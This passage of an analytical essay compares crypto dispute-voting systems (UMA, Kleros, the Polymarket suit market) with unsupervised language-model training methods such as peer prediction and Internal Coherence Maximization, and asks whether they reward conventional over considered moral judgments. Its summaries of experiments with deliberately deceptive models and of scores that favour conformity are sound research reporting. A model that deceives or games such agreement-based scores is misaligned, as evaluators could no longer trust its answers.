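| She gives the expected verdict | +1.1 UMA | −10 UMA | F/3 | −5,000 PNK |
| She gives the verdict she thinks fair | −10 UMA | +1.1 UMA | −5,000 PNK | +10,000 PNK and F |

If the UMA voter is 80% sure that the expected verdict will win, she expects to lose 1.1 tokens by voting for it and 7.8 by voting for her own. Not voting costs her 10 tokens for certain. These losses are small compared with the reward that UMA pays for keeping tokens on deposit, which was 20.7% a year when Lee, in *UMA Emissions Reduction #3*, proposed cutting it in 2026. On her deposit, that is 2,070 tokens a year, so it would take about 207 fines in a year to cancel out her reward. One voter replied that the fine for a missed vote was unreasonably high. Lee answered that UMA deliberately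 makes it costly not to vote, but was open to lowering the fine because the number of votes had grown so much.

Appeals at Kleros can help the dissenter. If a larger jury reverses the verdict, she collects both of the other jurors' deposits and all the fees, which Nethermind calls the "lone voice of reason" effect. In this example she does better by dissenting whenever she thinks the chance of reversal is above 25%, however large the fees are. This is the only rule described so far that pays a dissenter extra because others later agree with her.

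But the appeal jurors are the ones who must be persuaded, and they also earn money by matching the final verdict. A juror who thinks the first jury was careless may reasonably hope that a larger one will read the evidence. If she holds a moral view that most people reject, a larger jury will probably reject it too. Someone also has to pay for the appeal before it can take place.

Critics have objected that jurors may settle on the easiest answer. A legal commentary on Oxford Law Blogs (2026) notes that the system gives jurors a reason to consider what other jurors will think. In Cyberjustice Laboratory's *Kleros*, a reply to one critic, the service's defenders acknowledge a risk that the focal answer will suit the least sophisticated members of the community, but argue that payment and appeals make jurors less likely to vote without deliberating.

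Kleros' *Uncommon answers* considers a juror who always gives the usual answer without reading the case. If that answer wins 90% of the time, she profits on average as long as her deposit is less than nine times her fee (leaving aside what jurors win from each other). The paper proposes a lower fee and a larger deposit for the usual answer, similar to the Peer Truth Serum. This would discourage laziness, but a juror who gave an uncommon answer would still earn its higher fee only if that answer won.

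### Whether the president wore a suit

Neither system was built for moral questions. UMA's *DVM 2.0 FAQ* tells voters that every question will concern "the state of the world at a particular time". UMA also claims to handle "intersubjective" questions, which lie between hard fact and personal opinion, but it uses the term for matters on which informed observers widely agree. UMA disputes can therefore show how people vote when a question calls for judgment and they lose money for being in the minority, but not whether someone would abandon a moral conviction to avoid a fine.

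The best-known of these disputes arose on Polymarket, a website where people bet on events using cryptocurrency. On 22 May 2025 it opened a market called "Will Zelenskyy wear a suit before July?" Bets on "Yes" would pay if anyone photographed or filmed the Ukrainian president, Volodymyr Zelenskyy, in a suit by the end of 30 June. Zelenskyy had worn military-style clothes since the Russian invasion out of solidarity with soldiers and, according to Polymarket Guide's *Final Reflections*, had publicly vowed not to wear a suit until the war ended.

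In late June, Zelenskyy wore a tailored jacket and a button-up shirt to a NATO summit, according to 404 Media's *Polymarket Gamblers Go to War Over Whether Zelenskyy Wore a Suit*. An account run by Polymarket users posted that he was "in a suit". InGame reports that several news outlets called it a suit, as did its designer, "though not a traditional one". CryptoSlate's *Polymarket faces backlash over disputed $200M Zelensky ‘suit’ market* gives a menswear expert's reasons why the outfit both was and wasn't a suit. Bankless points out that an identical market in May had ended in "No", although Zelenskyy had worn a similar black outfit while it was open.

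Someone proposed "Yes", someone else challenged it, and UMA's token holders voted three times. Polymarket Guide's *Market Resolution and Response*, part of an unofficial handbook, gives the results.

| Dispute | Yes | Not yet | No | Unknown (50–50) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 25 June | 7.26% | 92.74% | | |
| 30 June | 6.00% | 93.76% | 0.24% | |
| 4 July | 5.44% | 1.30% | 93.25% | 0.02% |

The third vote was necessary because, according to Polymarket Guide's *The Final Vote*, someone had submitted the second proposal eight minutes before the deadline, when "No" could not yet be the right answer. The market closed as "No" on 8 July, after people had traded $242 million on it.

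People who had bet on "Yes" were furious. The Defiant's *Polymarket Controversy Heats Up After the Zelenskyy Suit Market Resolves* quotes one who wrote that reputable outlets had published more than enough articles to settle the matter and that large token holders had manipulated the vote. Others blamed Polymarket for not clarifying the question in time. A UMA member defended the process to DL News, saying the rules required voters to judge what the media believed, not what they believed themselves. If so, voters had to report a belief about other people, as raters do under the Krupka-Weber method.

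The votes fit the idea that a fine leads people to choose the answer they expect to win. The outfit was hard to classify and the press tended to call it a suit, yet more than 92% of the voting tokens went the same way each time. After the first vote, the result of the next was easy to guess. UMA.rocks, one of the largest groups voting on behalf of other holders, announced on 6 July that it would choose 50–50, but that option received almost no votes, so the group evidently voted differently.

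The precedent, however, gave voters an honest reason to reach the same verdict. Someone who had accepted "No" in May could think it unfair to decide differently about a similar outfit in June. The fine was also small. In the last round, a voter with 10,000 tokens on deposit lost 10 tokens for voting "Yes" or earned about 0.7 for voting "No", plus a share of the fines on people who didn't vote.

Voters' bets may have mattered more than the fines. Mint's *The mysterious crypto judges who settle polymarket disputes*, which reprints a Wall Street Journal investigation from May 2026, reports that at least one voter had money on the outcome in nearly a fifth of disputes over the previous year. In most disputes, the ten largest wallets held more than half of the votes. To predict the majority, a voter may therefore need to consider only about ten people, some of whom have placed bets. The suit vote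 is therefore weak evidence about the effect of fines alone, and poor evidence of what an informed public would have said.

One of these interested voters, known as Scout, told the Journal that his bets made him more careful and that voters without bets spent five minutes at most on a dispute. He was defending his own conduct, but his remark suggests that a fine of 0.1% gives voters little reason to research a dispute, let alone reflect on it.

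### Reputation and written rules

Defenders of these systems say that voters can lose more than a fine. If UMA's answers became unreliable, nobody would want its tokens, so large holders who voted for a false answer would reduce the value of their own tokens. UMA makes holders wait seven days to withdraw a deposit so that they can't sell before the price falls, though it admits that a cheat could probably still recover some of the tokens' value. A spokesman for Risk Labs, the foundation that oversees UMA, told the Journal that he had never seen credible evidence of manipulation. Polymarket has occasionally overruled UMA but still uses it. According to The Block's *Polymarket rolls out V2 upgrade with single ERC-1155 positions contract, pUSD collateral* (2026), Polymarket's new software can take answers from UMA, a rival called Chainlink or other sources.

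Concern for reputation is a good safeguard against obviously false answers, but on a moral question it would favour whatever answer customers already found acceptable. Token holders on a London panel in 1780 would have had reason to fear that a verdict against the slave trade would drive merchants away.

Written rules are a better defence because they give voters something to agree on besides their guesses about one another's votes. UMA refers voters to a published standard for each type of question and to the wording of the question, which often names a source. If Polymarket had defined a suit as a jacket and trousers cut from the same cloth, voters could have checked the photographs. A moral panel could similarly receive a written principle, such as that nobody may own another person. Its members would then agree that the slave trade was wrong, but whoever wrote the principle would have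 decided the question for them. Rawls would not have counted their verdicts as considered judgments either, because the members would only have applied a principle.

UMA's token holders also vote on how to run the service, such as how to spend its budget. On these questions, UMA fines people who don't vote but not those who vote against the consensus, so that token holders can "vote their personal opinions".

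## Language models scored by how well their answers predict each other

AI developers also need to reward answers they cannot check. A language model is a program that learns to predict text from an enormous collection of writing, a stage called pretraining. Developers then train it further on answers that people have written or rated. This works badly when the raters can't tell a correct answer from a convincing one, which becomes more likely as models become better than people at some tasks. Some researchers have therefore tried replacing the raters with agreement payments. The model earns a score instead of money, and developers adjust it to give high-scoring answers more often.

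### Predicting Bob's answer from Alice's

Qiu, Carroll and Allen (2026), in *Truthfulness Despite Weak Supervision*, apply peer prediction to groups of models. Several models, the participants, answer the same question. A separate model, the expert, then estimates how likely one participant was to give its answer, both with and without reading another participant's answer. The instructions call the two participants Alice and Bob and describe them as students who work separately. Alice's score is

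log Pr(Bob's answer | Alice's answer) − log Pr(Bob's answer)

The score is positive if Alice's answer helps the expert predict Bob's more accurately. The researchers score every pair of participants in both directions and add up the results. The expert also sees the pair's answers to three other questions, which give it some idea of how they usually answer.

On the London panel, this rule differs from the logarithmic rule only in subtracting the second term. A dissenter expects to score 0.0026 if she says "wrong" and −0.0028 if she says "permissible", so honesty still raises her expected score by only about 0.005. But the subtraction removes the reward for unanimity. If everyone says "permissible" and the expert expects this, both probabilities are 1 and everyone scores 0, while honest members average 0.0011.

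Qiu and colleagues prove a general version of this result for participants and experts who share a prior. Honest reporting is then an equilibrium, and no other equilibrium gives any participant a higher expected score. The proof uses the fact that when everyone is honest, Alice's average score equals the mutual information between her answer and Bob's. Altering either answer according to some rule can't increase that information.

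The theorem assumes that each participant's only private information is its own answer. But in the tests, answers were typically 300 to 1,000 words long and the score covered the full text, so two models could gain from a shared writing style. "Honest" here means only that a model reports the answer it would have given anyway. If every model would have given the conventional answer, they all earn the full honest score by repeating it.

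### Participants with different priors

A common prior is hardly more realistic for models trained on different data than it is for people. In a second theorem, Qiu and colleagues let the priors differ, provided that those of the participants and the experts are random draws from the same population. Honesty is then an approximate equilibrium, in which nobody can gain more than a small amount ε by lying. This holds with probability 1 − δ if there are at least this many participants, and as many experts:

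16(I₀ + L₀)/ε × log((I₀ + L₀)/ε + |A|/δ)

Here |A| is the number of possible answers, I₀ limits how strongly one participant's answer can indicate another's, and L₀ limits how far two priors can differ about the same answer. The pool has to be large and varied because a lie that suits one expert's outlook tends to fail with others.

The theorem may require a very large pool for a case like the London panel. A dissenter there gains only 0.005 by being honest, so a guarantee with a larger ε would allow her to do better by lying. If members' prior estimates for "wrong" range from 20% to 40%, L₀ is about 0.69. I₀ is 0.11, based on the panel's figures. For a probability of 95%, the formula then requires about 13,500 members and as many experts. (One line of the proof has ε² where the theorem has ε, and with ε² the number would be in the millions.) The researchers' experiments mostly used a handful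 of participants and one expert, so they test the method without meeting the theorem's conditions.

### Tests on exam questions

Qiu and colleagues tried the method on 37,079 questions from exams and school tests. They had the correct answers but left them out of the scoring. The models they used, nearly all from 2024, have between 135 million and 405 billion parameters, the adjustable numbers that determine how a model behaves.

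In the training experiment, the researchers trained an 8-billion-parameter version of Meta's Llama 3.1 on 50,000 deceptive answers, which lowered its accuracy. They then trained it on 120,000 pairs of answers, each pairing a high-scoring answer with a low-scoring one. This restored most of the lost accuracy, although the expert was the smallest model of all. Training instead on marks out of ten from a 7-billion-parameter model restored less.

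They also measured the correlation between an answer's score and whether it was correct, using participants with 0.5 to 8 billion parameters. The correlations, shown in the table, are low partly because an answer can only be right or wrong, while scores vary continuously.

| Parameters of the expert or judge | Peer prediction | Marks out of ten |
|---|---|---|
| 135 million | 0.10 | 0.04 |
| 500 million | 0.19 | −0.02 |
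| 3 billion | −0.04 | 0.19 |
| 7 billion | −0.16 | 0.24 |

The method worked best with a small expert and failed with a large one. Qiu and colleagues explain that a weak expert can't work out the answer itself and so depends more on what it reads, which means a misleading answer lowers the score of the participant that gave it by more. Some of their results on deception fit this. An expert with 360 million parameters scored the honest version of a 3-billion-parameter model above a deceptive version on 80% of questions. But the highest figure, 81%, came from an expert with 7 billion parameters and participants with only 1.5 billion, and one expert with 3 billion parameters scored the honest version of a larger model higher only 44% of the time. Anyone using the method would therefore have to test an expert on questions with known answers before relying on it.

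The questions cover 85 domains, including philosophy, law and the humanities. One source, MMLU, contains question sets on moral disputes and moral scenarios, but Qiu and colleagues discuss no separate result for moral questions. The closest result they discuss is for the humanities, where models' average scores had almost no correlation with their accuracy (0.02). The correlation was 0.80 in mathematics, 0.82 in biology and −0.56 in general knowledge. The researchers suspect that participants' priors differ more outside the sciences. If so, moral questions would be among the hardest for this method.

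### A lone dissenting model

In one experiment, Qiu and colleagues told some of four identical models to deceive. With a 7-billion-parameter expert, the deceptive models scored worse than the honest ones while they were a minority and better once they made up half the group. With a much smaller expert, the honest models usually still scored better. Groups with equal numbers of honest and deceptive models, or with models from different developers, gave similar results to the main tests, so the method doesn't simply reward resemblance to the majority. But a minority view that is later vindicated differs from these honest answers, because the models that give the conventional answer are being honest too.

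In an invented example, 10% of models judge an act wrong, and when one model does, there is a 40% chance that another does too. The expert knows these figures. An answer of "wrong" scores 1.39 if the other model also answers "wrong" and −0.41 if it doesn't. An answer of "not wrong" scores −0.41 if the other model answers "wrong" and 0.04 if it doesn't. A model that judges the act wrong does better on average by saying so, as the theorem requires. But if it is the only one of four models to say so, it averages −0.41, the lowest score in the group. The researchers train on the highest- and lowest-scoring answers to each question, so its answer would become an example of what to avoid. If one of the other three models also answered "wrong", both would average 0.19 and outscore the remaining two.

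### Labels that predict one another

Wen, Ankner and colleagues (2025), in *Unsupervised Elicitation of Language Models*, look for agreement among a single model's own answers. Their method, Internal Coherence Maximization, starts from a list of claims and no answer key. The model has to mark each claim true or false. To score a complete set of labels, the researchers hide each label in turn, show the model all the others, and record how probable it finds the hidden one. The sum of the logarithms of these probabilities is the *mutual predictability* of the labels. The full score is

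α × mutual predictability − number of contradictions

where the researchers usually set α at 50.

The second term is there because marking every claim "true" makes each label easy to predict from the rest, just as a unanimous panel is easy to predict. It uses only simple rules, such as that two different answers to the same sum can't both be true. Without this term, the method nearly always gave every claim the same label on a task of choosing the more helpful and harmless of two answers.

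They illustrate the score with four claims:

- lying is more harmless than honesty
- honesty is more harmless than lying
- cheating on a software test is more harmless than writing correct code
- writing correct code is more harmless than cheating on a software test

The consistency rule allows only one claim in each pair to be true. A model trained on a lot of text about honesty easily predicts "true" for the second claim from "true" for the fourth, and vice versa, so the labels false, true, false, true get a high score.

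A few thousand claims have too many combinations of labels to try them all, so the method searches for a high-scoring one. It labels eight claims at random, then repeatedly picks a claim, gives it the label the model rates most probable given the other labels, and repairs any contradiction this causes. It keeps the change if the total score rises. It also keeps some changes that lower the score, but less and less often as the search goes on. Because it can return to claims it has already labelled, poor initial labels do limited harm. After the search, the researchers train the model on the resulting labels.

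Llama 3.1 models trained on their own labels did nearly as well as those trained on correct labels, scoring 90.9% against 92.0% on questions about common misconceptions and 77.0% against 78.1% on school mathematics. On choosing the more helpful answer, they scored 68.0%, compared with 65.5% for models trained on crowd workers' labels. Wen and colleagues first suspected that the correct labels had leaked into the experiment, so they repeated it with a copy of the data that contained none. They also used the method to train an assistant based on Claude 4 Sonnet. On average it matched an assistant trained on human labels, scoring better on conversation and safety and worse on mathematics and programming.

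### Poems about the sun

Wen and colleagues also designed a task on which the method had to fail. They imagined someone who loves poems about the sun, made pairs of poems in which only one contained the word "sun", and counted that one as better. The model was told only to judge which poem was better, and its labels were no more accurate than guesses. They argue that the method can find only concepts that are *salient* to the model, meaning prominent in what it learned during pretraining, and that the model's idea of a good poem had nothing to do with the sun.

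A moral view can be unusual in the same way. If hardly anyone in the pretraining text holds it, the model has little to build that view's idea of "wrong" from. A minority view can still score well, because a view that many writers have defended may be salient even if most people reject it. But the score also favours simple patterns. Suppose a model labels the forty practices from the earlier panel and finds each conventional label 95% predictable from the others. The verdicts that reflection supports differ from convention on twelve practices, for various reasons, so the model finds each of the forty reflective verdicts only 80% predictable. With α at 50, the conventional labels score about 344 points higher if neither set contradicts itself. The reflective verdicts would score higher if they followed from one principle that the model had often read about, such as that nobody may own another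 person.

Adjusting labels until they fit together resembles the search for Rawls's reflective equilibrium. But Rawls began with considered judgments, whereas the method begins with eight random labels, and the rest depend on what the model learned in training. Defenders of slavery also had coherent doctrines, and a model trained mainly on their books could produce labels that were just as easy to predict from one another.

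### Everyday morality without an answer key

Alizadeh, Gilardi and Samei (2026), in *Unsupervised Elicitation of Moral Values from Language Models*, applied Internal Coherence Maximization to moral questions. They used the pretrained versions of four models from 2024 (Mistral 7B, OLMo 2 13B and two sizes of Llama 3.1), before the developers trained them further. For comparison, they asked both the pretrained versions and the finished chatbots the same questions directly.

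Norm Bank is a collection of about 1.7 million everyday moral judgments by crowd workers. One item is the claim that it is polite to quit a job with no notice. On a sample of 2,024 items, the method's labels matched the crowd's at least 81% of the time with every model. They matched the crowd more often than the answers of the pretrained models and the chatbots did, and training on them worked about as well as training on the crowd's own judgments.

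ETHICS, the second benchmark, divides its questions by moral theory. Alizadeh and colleagues sampled 1,024 items from each of four kinds. The commonsense items describe an act, such as feeding a neighbour's dog expired meat, and ask whether it was clearly wrong. Accuracy on these rose from 65% to 86% with the smallest Llama and from 67% to 96% with Mistral. The utilitarian items ask which of two situations is more pleasant, such as a game of hide and seek that keeps a little brother giggling or one that tires him out enough to nap without whining. Accuracy on these rose only from 52% to 60% with the smallest Llama, from 49% to 60% with Mistral, and from 76% to 82% with the largest Llama. On questions about duties and about justice, the smallest Llama improved from about 58% to 80%.

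Alizadeh and colleagues conclude that pretrained models already have much of the moral reasoning capacity that developers try to teach them, and that the method brings it out. The evidence supports part of this conclusion well. The method used no moral labels, so its agreement with the crowd must come from something the models learned in pretraining, and the finished chatbots agreed with the crowd less. Larger Llama models did better. The researchers still want people to check the results.

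However, the benchmarks cannot show whether the models had learned considered judgments or conventional ones. Norm Bank is intended as a record of what participants thought, with no claim that they were right. On the batch of forty practices, a model that always gave the verdict reflection supports would score 70% against a key of conventional answers, while a model that repeated convention would score 100%. A model that has absorbed public opinion should therefore score high on Norm Bank, whatever else it can do.

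A different drawback of ETHICS is that it includes only items on which annotators largely agreed, for example four out of five. Suppose this rule had been applied in London in 1780, when 30% of people judged the slave trade wrong. Five randomly chosen Londoners would have agreed strongly enough to keep the question about 56% of the time, and in 94% of those cases the recorded answer would have been "permissible". The rule removes many of the questions on which a minority view might be vindicated, and scores most of the remaining ones against the minority. ETHICS also takes its longer commonsense cases from a Reddit forum where users vote on who behaved badly, so the models may have seen some of the verdicts during pretraining.

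In a further test, Alizadeh and colleagues combined 38 statements based on the Universal Declaration of Human Rights with 213 kinds of people, such as refugees, the rich and people from Norway, to make 8,094 statements. When asked directly, the models failed on 11.97% of these and the chatbots on 9.85%, while the method's labels failed on 4.1%. The researchers see this as a reduction in social bias. It is the result most favourable to groups whose rights people have often denied. The gains were smallest for religion, sexual orientation and gender identity.

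Some of those failures may not show bias. The statements are about how the world is, such as that a group "are arbitrarily arrested, detained, or exiled". The researchers mark this one as reversed, so a model presumably passes by denying it for every group. A model that agreed with it for people from North Korea would fail for giving an accurate description. All the models did better when the statements said what rights people *should* have. The test also scores answers against a published declaration, so here too the score measures agreement with a standard that other people had already accepted.

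Alizadeh and colleagues then used the method to train a model that scores answers to moral questions, and used those scores to train a second model. They report that the second model's answers won 71.7% of comparisons with answers from a model trained on human labels, but they don't say who judged the comparisons.

### Political leaning in place of accuracy

A model's labels can also follow a salient feature that nobody asked about. Canavan, Shrivastava and colleagues (2026), in *Three Concrete Challenges and Two Hopes for the Safety of Unsupervised Elicitation*, tested several methods that use no correct answers, or only the answers to much easier questions. One was a procedure in which the model repeatedly relabels examples using its own earlier labels. They tested it in place of Internal Coherence Maximization, which takes much more computing. An earlier study by several of the same researchers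 found the two about equally accurate. The other methods mostly read the model's internal activity instead of its answers.

Canavan and colleagues gave the smaller Llama 3.1 model comments from the fact-checking website PolitiFact. Each comment had one label for factual accuracy and another for political leaning, and the two were unrelated. When the instructions specified political leaning, every method found it. When they specified accuracy, every method still produced labels that matched political leaning better, except for a set of methods that combined many weak readings of the model's internal activity.

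The researchers found the same effect in mathematics. When they added a remark that a professor favoured one of two solutions, chosen at random, the accuracy of most methods fell by more than ten percentage points. Extra punctuation in one solution mostly lowered it by less than five points, and a change of tense by less than two. Canavan and colleagues suspect that the professor's opinion is more salient to the model. If so, these methods are vulnerable to the equivalent of signals that take little effort to observe, even though a single model has nobody to coordinate with. Moral claims often reveal their author's politics, so someone paying for moral verdicts might get judgments based on politics instead.

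In another experiment, which used the larger Llama 3.1 (70 billion parameters), Canavan and colleagues mixed solutions to school mathematics problems with political claims about what ought to be done, such as that the law should treat the right to bear arms as fundamental to personal liberty. They thought a good method would score correct solutions high, incorrect ones low, and the political claims in between, because those claims have no objectively correct answer.

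They checked the mathematics by the chance that a correct solution outscored an incorrect one, and some methods passed 0.8, where guessing would give 0.5. To compare confidence, they calculated

relative confidence = ½ × variance of the mathematics scores / variance of all the scores

This figure approaches 100% if the political claims all get the same score, in the middle of the mathematics scores, and is 50% if the two kinds of claim have the same distribution of scores. Every method that lacked correct answers to the questions themselves stayed below 60%. If the two kinds have the same average score, 60% means the political scores were about 82% as widely spread as the mathematical ones. These methods therefore scored political claims, such as those about gun rights, with roughly as much confidence as mathematical ones.

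Canavan and colleagues acknowledge that the mixture was artificial, and one method seemed mainly to separate the mathematics from the politics. A moral realist would also object that political claims can be true or false. But she would still want a method to show which questions are contested, and the scores did little to show this.

### Models that make the same mistakes

Both approaches rely on agreement, between models or between a model's own labels, and agreement is weaker evidence when mistakes are shared. Measurements from 2026 appear to differ on how often different models make the same mistake. In *LLMs as a Jury*, Liu (2026) put questions to four models from different developers, Qwen3-235B, DeepSeek-V3.2, Claude Sonnet 4.6 and Kimi K2.5, all released in 2025 or 2026, and took their most common answer. On one set of mathematics competition problems, this answer was correct 57% of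 the time, compared with 37% for the most common of twelve answers from a single model. Liu argues that wrong answers vary more across independent models than across repeated attempts by one model.

How well this works depends on the subject. The four models never all gave the same wrong answer to a problem in two mathematics competitions, but they did on 3% of a set of graduate science questions and on 14.3% of MMLU-Pro, a test of general knowledge with ten options per question. Comparing the models' answers could not have revealed these errors, because all four agreed.

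Manrique, Gutiérrez and colleagues (2026), in *Do Large Language Models Know Colombian Law?*, found more overlap. They gave 305 multiple-choice questions, with four options each, to fifteen models released between 2024 and 2026, including GPT-5.4 and Gemini 3.1 Pro. When models got a question wrong, they chose the same wrong option 87% of the time on average. The researchers don't explain how they counted questions that only one model got wrong, which could inflate this figure. The majority answer was correct on 84.3% of the questions, compared with 90.5% for the best single model, and at least one model was right on 98.4%. A payer who trusted the majority would therefore have overruled a correct minority on about 14% of the questions.

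The difference probably depends on how many tempting wrong answers a question has. A difficult mathematics problem has countless wrong answers, so two models rarely give the same one, whereas a legal question may have one attractive wrong option. On a moral question with two possible answers, two wrong models must agree. Liu's formula for unanimous errors multiplies the chance that all the models are wrong by the chance that they pick the same wrong answer, and with two answers the second chance is 1. If four models each have a 70% chance of reaching the verdict that reflection supports, and their errors are independent, all four will be wrong on 0.8% of questions. With a correlation of 0.3 between their errors, the formula gives 6.6%, and with a correlation of 0.6, about 16%. Models that learned about morality from similar texts may well have correlated errors, but neither study measured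 this on moral questions.

One of the Colombian questions, on when the criminal law begins to protect human life, is close to a moral question. All fifteen models got it wrong. Manrique and colleagues list "contested doctrine" as the likely cause, which suggests that some jurists would disagree with the answer key.
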